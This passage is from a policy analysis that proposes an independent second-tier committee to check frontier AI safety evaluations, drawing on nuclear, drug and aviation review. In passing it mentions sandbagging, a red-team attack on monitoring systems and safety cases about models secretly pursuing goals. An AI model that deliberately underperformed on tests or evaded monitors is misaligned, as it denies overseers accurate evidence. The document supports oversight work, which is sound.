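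A bigger weakness is that the formal outside review can currently arrive after the decision it is supposed to check. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to do about the model. The report then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Outside reviewers receive it within a week after that. Anthropic may consult outsiders informally while it writes the report, and it says it will work toward finishing the full review before the board sees the report.

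The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the company had surveyed its employees on schedule and still miss everything METR objected to.

### Boards and safety committees

Anthropic's Trust could become an important part of the system. On April 29, the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This gives the company less control over referrals, since the trustees can demand a review that the two conditions would not require.

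The trustees had not used this power for the next big risk report, in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed an outside review first among the things that would settle doubts about that report. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trustees should at least ask for one next time. METR's list of its work includes another round of risk assessments from August to October 2026, so outsiders were still examining developers' risks. But a power to refer cases does little to deter staff who expect the trustees not to use it.

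The board and the Trust ordinarily learn of Anthropic's decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve a report only if its case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create much of the same risk anyway. Requiring extra approval in that case is sensible, because a company in a race will find that argument very attractive.

OpenAI gave its board a more direct role in September 2024, when it announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would be briefed on the safety evaluations for major models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The committee therefore examines the first-tier reviewers' conclusion before the release decision. It can also stop a release, which the ACRS cannot do for a reactor. But its members get their information from the company, and they do not publish letters as the ACRS does, so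 outsiders have little evidence of how often they disagree with the staff.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers serious cases to internal councils of senior staff. Such councils can bring in people who know the technology well and did not run the tests, but these people still work for the same company as the testers and want the same product to succeed.

Boards and councils have one clear advantage over METR, because they can act on what they find. It would be stronger to have an outside reviewer report to a committee that can delay a release. Anthropic's Trust can already request an outside review, but under the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision about the model.

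### Europe's scientific panel and the American laws

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

The panel mostly reviews models rather than the AI Office's conclusions about them. The Act does not require the AI Office to send the panel its draft findings, whereas Europe's device panels start from the notified body's own report. If the panel issued an alert about a model that the AI Office had already examined, it would in effect challenge the Office's judgment, but the Office could decide to do nothing. Panel members can raise dangers that nobody asked them about, a freedom that the ACRS is losing.

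The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. This should increase the number of first-tier reviewers, but the code does not assign anyone to check those reviewers.

American lawmakers have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to say how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by saying that none were. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on developers' published safety plans and incident reports.

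Other proposals would create new reviewers. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI models as safe. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 to make developers submit advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. Both would put someone other than the developer in the first tier, which could be a big improvement. But the private certifiers would resemble Europe's notified bodies, and someone would need to check whether they were too easy on applicants.

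### Evidence that AI reviewers have accommodated developers

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed where the company had fallen short. Its latest round of evaluations had been three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated its abilities. Tests in one field were not designed to show that the model was as far below the danger threshold as the policy required.

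In these cases, staff accepted weaker evidence than their rules required, although Anthropic judged that the resulting risk was minimal. The company deserves credit for publishing them. It then changed the rules, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropping the specific safety margin, which its methods could not measure reliably. Both changes may have been right, and Anthropic explained them openly. However, when a reactor engineer misses a requirement, her employer usually cannot rewrite it.

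The same problem came up in 2026, when Anthropic revised two danger thresholds. According to The Next Web, until May the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Anthropic then changed it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It said the new wording fitted the danger better, and it also revised its threshold for automated research because that had proved hard to define. An outside reviewer who judges a model only against the current threshold could miss the effect of moving it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

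The five employees who changed or clarified their survey answers are harder to interpret. They may have misread a confusing question, or they may have found it uncomfortable to tell a colleague, in a direct message, that the company's new model was close to a dangerous threshold. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations. It could have learned more by speaking to the employees itself.

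There is less evidence about whether outside evaluators are independent. METR depends on Anthropic for access and free computing, and it endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion in both of its 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6. As with the FDA's committees, agreement alone cannot show whether the reviewer was independent. METR's published criticism is better evidence, since an organization anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call Anthropic's main evidence inadequate. But METR agreed to let Anthropic veto publication, so readers can see only the reviews that Anthropic allowed.

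## What an equivalent check on AI reviewers would need

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on terms that let Anthropic block publication. A reactor company has no such power over the ACRS. Several proposals would give AI a more permanent second tier of review, though no prominent one seems to be modeled on the ACRS.

### Who has proposed a second tier for AI

The closest proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for private auditors to examine AI developers and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to examine the auditors. The nonprofit would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with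 the same access as the first.

Several people at METR and Apollo Research co-wrote the paper, and such a body might inspect those organizations' own evaluations. But the body would mainly judge auditors on their records. It might punish an auditor for accepting weak evidence last year, but it would not necessarily read the evidence before the developer released the model. The ACRS, by contrast, reads a draft before the NRC issues a license.

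A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) suggests that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" and that the two sides debate in person, in a format modelled on FDA advisory committee meetings. The outside experts would have a reason to look hard for faults, which a neutral panel may lack. However, the officials who heard both sides would still decide, and nobody would check their decision.

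ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a licensing agency whose board would have a scientific advisory group. Like the ACRS, the group would advise people who can refuse a license. ControlAI describes the group's job as giving expert input on AI's capabilities, risks and safety measures, which is broader than checking the staff's conclusion about one model.

The proposal with the most political support would mainly create a first tier. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would share models with it up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before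 being deployed in the United States.

Under a plan described by Fortune (2026), AI companies would fund the body and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee it. The SEC would formally be a second tier, but its expertise is in finance. It could more easily check whether the body had followed its own rules than whether the body had underestimated a model's ability to help build a biological weapon.

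### Whom the committee would advise

The ACRS, the FDA's committees and the FAA's boards all advise agencies that can withhold approval, but no American agency licenses frontier AI. The White House announced on August 3, 2026, that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish the framework or the testing metrics, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In late October, a task force under Jay Clayton was still working out the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

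If no agency licenses AI, a second-tier committee could advise another body that can make a company wait. A developer's board may be able to delay a release, and the EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers. A government purchasing department could also require a letter from the committee before buying AI, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying it for health care or defense.

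The ACRS worked for four years before Congress wrote it into law, so a committee can start work without a statute. But the ACRS advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which could already refuse permits during those years. An AI committee that advised only a company's own board would have much less influence if the board wanted the release.

### Which models it would review

The FDA's record suggests that an agency free to choose which cases to refer will refer few, so some reviews should be compulsory. One workable trigger is a model significantly more capable than any the committee has already reviewed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already uses a similar test to decide when the company must publish an extra risk analysis between its regular reports. The requirement also covers models that only its own staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated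 research.

The trigger should also apply to models used only inside a company. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026. METR began its review of the section on automated research ten days later but limited its conclusions to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excluded Mythos Preview. When METR published its review on May 8, Anthropic's staff had had access to Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks.

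The ACRS never reviewed the decision to delay the inspection at Davis-Besse because it was not a license application. Some important AI decisions similarly involve no new model, such as redefining a danger threshold, weakening a safeguard, or giving a model access to more of a company's systems. These decisions should trigger a review, as should a serious incident.

Neither the developer nor the first-tier team should be able to decline a second-tier review, because either might want to hide a weak first-tier review. Bowen and colleagues suggest an arrangement for reactors that would also suit AI: the NRC staff and the ACRS would meet early to discuss whether a review is worthwhile, and the ACRS would have the final say.

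The committee could also do a shorter review instead of declining. After eight license renewals, the ACRS dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee's session, cutting the time that companies and NRC staff spent with it by two-thirds. The AI committee could similarly shorten its reviews of minor updates to models it already knows. It should still fully review a few of these updates, chosen at random, to learn what the shorter reviews miss.

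### Finding members and keeping them independent

Many of the people with the best understanding of frontier models work for the companies that make them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says the scarcest resource is people who can test these models in a scientifically valid way. Reviewers who are more independent may also know less. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) warns that an ethics board may have less time and less hands-on experience than a developer's safety team.

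The shortage is probably less severe for reviewing arguments than for running tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The six reviewers included specialists in the safety of other engineered systems, and some had never worked on a safety case.

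The reviewers still found important gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. It argued that only a model as good at stealth as the most skilled humans could cause such harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, was weaker because the firm's losses of more than $460 million fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

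A committee could therefore draw many of its members from safety engineering, statistics, security, biology and psychology, but it would still need a few people who have built or tested frontier models. Former employees of developers could serve after a waiting period if they stayed out of cases involving their old employer. The committee also needs a conflict rule for first-tier evaluators, because someone from METR may be independent of Anthropic but should not judge METR's own work.

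The rules for appointing and removing members matter as much as their backgrounds. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. This would be easier to detect if members regularly disclosed their finances.

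Governments can also undermine a committee, as the US government did when it dismissed all 17 members of its vaccine committee. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. No single government could then replace the whole board, but governments may refuse to share security secrets with one another's appointees. Staggered terms, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, would be simpler to arrange within one country.

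### Access and publication

Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from published documents. They could judge DeepMind's reasoning but could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the safety case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. METR's private access to Anthropic's survey let it find a mistake that outside readers could not have seen.

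A second tier would need that kind of access and the first-tier reviewers' notes. The final report might not mention a test that the team dropped because the developer objected, but the notes would show the request, the objection and the decision. Reviewers might write less down if they knew a committee would read their notes, so the rules should require a short log of every change to the evaluation plan and the reason for it.

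Companies will worry about trade secrets, and governments about weapons and cyberattacks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The committee can reduce this risk by not keeping copies of the models. Its staff could run tests on computers at the developer's site, and a few members could read the most sensitive documents there under a strict confidentiality agreement.

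Nguyen and colleagues also recommend deciding before the first review what will be public, what will go only to the developer, and what the government will classify. They expect officials to classify more and more if nobody sets a limit.

A developer should be able to ask for specific redactions but not to block a letter. Companies have already accepted this for some publications. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several developers, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. If a developer and the committee disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator could decide.

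Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to say whether any redacted passage is important to their disagreements with the company. A committee should do the same, so that readers know whether a redaction hides only a trade secret or a central part of the argument.

### Written answers and a route for dissent

The committee should send its letter to the first-tier reviewers as well as the developer, and both should answer each recommendation in writing before the release. FAA staff must already give their project teams such answers. Anthropic's terms for external reviews do not require it to reply to each issue.

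Staff who disagree with their own team also need a way to reach the committee. Joram Hopenfeld's formal objection at the NRC led to an action plan, but Carlyle Michelson's informal warning before Three Mile Island had little effect.

Anthropic has some protections for dissenters. Its employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive reports does not work under the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect anyone who files a report from retaliation and to give its board quarterly updates. It also promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much.

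But a researcher who thinks a survey is too weak to support a conclusion may not be alleging a policy breach. She should be able to send that technical objection to the second tier without breaking her confidentiality agreement. Staff at METR and government institutes should have the same right. The committee would not have to investigate every objection, but it should record each one and explain what it did in response.

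### Repeating a sample of the tests

Reviewers can seldom tell from a report whether someone ran the tests properly. One remedy is to repeat a random sample of the tests, as engineers did with a fifth of auditors' readings in the Gujarat experiment.

Suppose a safety case relies on 20 evaluations, and the second tier repeats four, chosen at random after the results are in. If four of the 20 have serious faults, the chance of choosing at least one faulty evaluation is

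1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17) ≈ 62 percent.

If only one of the 20 evaluations is faulty, the chance of finding it is 20 percent. Random checks are therefore better at finding general carelessness than a single mistake. The committee should also deliberately choose one or two evaluations on which the whole safety case may depend.

Repeating a test exactly will not reveal a flaw in the test itself. Both teams will overestimate a model's abilities if it has trained on the questions, and underestimate them if it recognizes the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Some back-checks should therefore use a different test of the same ability, one that neither the developer nor the first tier has seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to train on auditors' questions, and that auditors plant distinctive data among them to detect cheating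 later.

Results from a different test are harder to interpret because the new test may be more difficult. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models and that evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are. The committee may have to conclude that two reasonable tests disagree and that nobody yet knows why. That disagreement is still worth knowing about before a release, especially if the first tier expressed great confidence in one of the tests.

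### A timetable for one model

Suppose a review team and a developer agree on an evaluation plan while a model is in training. The developer finishes the model on July 24, 2026, and the team accepts the safety case 60 days later, on September 22. METR says it published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on that date, but the rest of the example is invented.

The ACRS took about 3 to 11 percent of the total time for new reactor licenses and permits, a share that would be about 2 to 7 days out of 60. Its reviews of early site permits took an average of 2.4 months (73 days), and adding that to 60 days would more than double the wait. The table is based on the assumption that six people work on the review full-time.

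| Time for the second tier | Finish date | Work available | What reviewers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | September 24 | 12 person-days | Compare the results with the plan, check whether the conclusion follows, and read any dissents |
| 7 days | September 29 | 30 person-days | Also question both teams, read some test records, and repeat a few short tests |
| 2.4 months | December 4 | About 310 person-days | Also design new tests, attack the safeguards, and write a full case against release |

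Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. That is almost 80 person-days for one round of comments, without running any tests on the model. A seven-day review would allow less than half as much work.

Even a two-day review would find some faults. For example, anyone who saw Anthropic's survey questions could quickly notice how broad the lowest answer was. But METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems took one person three weeks, so it would not fit into a seven-day review unless several people divided the work.

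A 73-day review would delay results and limit how many models a committee could review. METR (2026) began reviewing the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 on February 11 and took about a month. Had it taken 73 days, it would have finished around April 25, two months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol came out on June 26, 88 days before its report on Opus 5.5. A committee that spent 73 days on each model, one at a time, would have had about two weeks between those two reviews and no time for any others.

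The committee could avoid most of the delay by starting earlier:

1. In June and July, while the model is still in training, one group of members reviews the evaluation plan. They ask for missing tests and better survey questions, and agree on which new findings would justify changing the plan.
2. From July 24 to September 22, as results arrive, the committee's staff repeat a sample of the evaluations.
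3. From September 22 to 29, different members read the finished safety case, the back-checks and any dissents. They publish a letter, and the developer and first-tier team reply before the release.
4. After the release, staff repeat some tests whenever the developer makes a major change to the model.

This adds a week to the schedule, plus the time the replies take, and gives the second tier several months to work. The developer also learns about a weak test while it is still easy to replace. The members who approved the plan do not judge the result, so nobody has to admit that their own plan was inadequate.

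An early review will miss abilities that appear only in the finished model, so the committee needs the final week and must be able to ask for more time if it finds something serious. Under Hassabis's proposal, the first tier would have at most 30 days. A committee with the same share of review time as the ACRS would have one to three days, so reviewing the plan in advance would matter even more.

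The letter should also expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Barrett and colleagues make a related point about DeepMind's safety case, which relied on Gemini lacking certain abilities. Developers are working to add some of those abilities because they make a product more useful. A letter could list the abilities, tools and safeguards it assumes, and lapse if any of them changes substantially.

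### Size and cost

In fiscal 2023 the ACRS produced 22 reports with a dozen part-time members, about two dozen staff and $5.4 million. An AI committee might have a similar number of cases. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and six developers doing the same would produce 12 to 24 a year.

If each of 22 reviews took 80 person-days, as Barrett and colleagues' did, they would take about 1,760 person-days a year. Twelve members working the ACRS maximum of 130 days each could supply 1,560, and staff could do the rest. If each review also included four repeated evaluations at ten person-days apiece, which is only a guess, that would add 880 person-days a year, or the work of about four full-time engineers. A staff of two dozen could do this and still handle security, records and meetings.

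The same budget would pay for fewer people in AI, because AI companies compete for many of those a second tier would need. The ACRS's federal staff cost an average of $172,000 each in 2023, and its members about $70,000. If an AI second tier paid everyone twice as much as the ACRS did, its budget would be about $10 million, excluding computing.

Computing is likely to be expensive, and developers may offer it free. A committee that accepted this offer would depend on companies it might have to criticize. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers commit to funding and model access together for several years, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either after an unfavorable finding.

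### AI systems as assistants

AI could do some of this work. It could compare thousands of test records with the evaluation plan, look for attempts to cheat, or rerun an analysis overnight. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize documents that are too sensitive for auditors to read directly. Such help could make a seven-day review much more thorough.

An AI assistant made by the developer under review would have the same problem as a Boeing employee certifying a Boeing airplane. The developer might have unintentionally trained it to find the company's arguments persuasive. If the assistant is itself the model under review, its answers are very weak evidence about whether it hides its abilities.

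A competitor's model avoids that conflict, but sending it confidential documents could expose one company's secrets to another. The committee could instead run a publicly downloadable model on its own computers, though that model may be less capable. None of these choices guarantees independent errors, because different companies' models are trained on much of the same text and may miss the same problems.

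The committee can measure how much an assistant adds to human review by planting faults in practice safety cases, as researchers planted medication errors for nurses to find. Suppose human reviewers miss 10 of 50 planted faults and the assistant, working alone, misses 15. If their errors were independent, about three faults would be missed by both. If they miss the same nine, the assistant has caught only one fault that the people missed, even though it found 35 of the 50.

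People may also stop checking a safety case carefully once an AI assistant has rated it as sound. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own views before reading the developer's assessment or discussing the case with each other. Committee members could do the same with an AI assistant by writing down their own concerns before reading its list.
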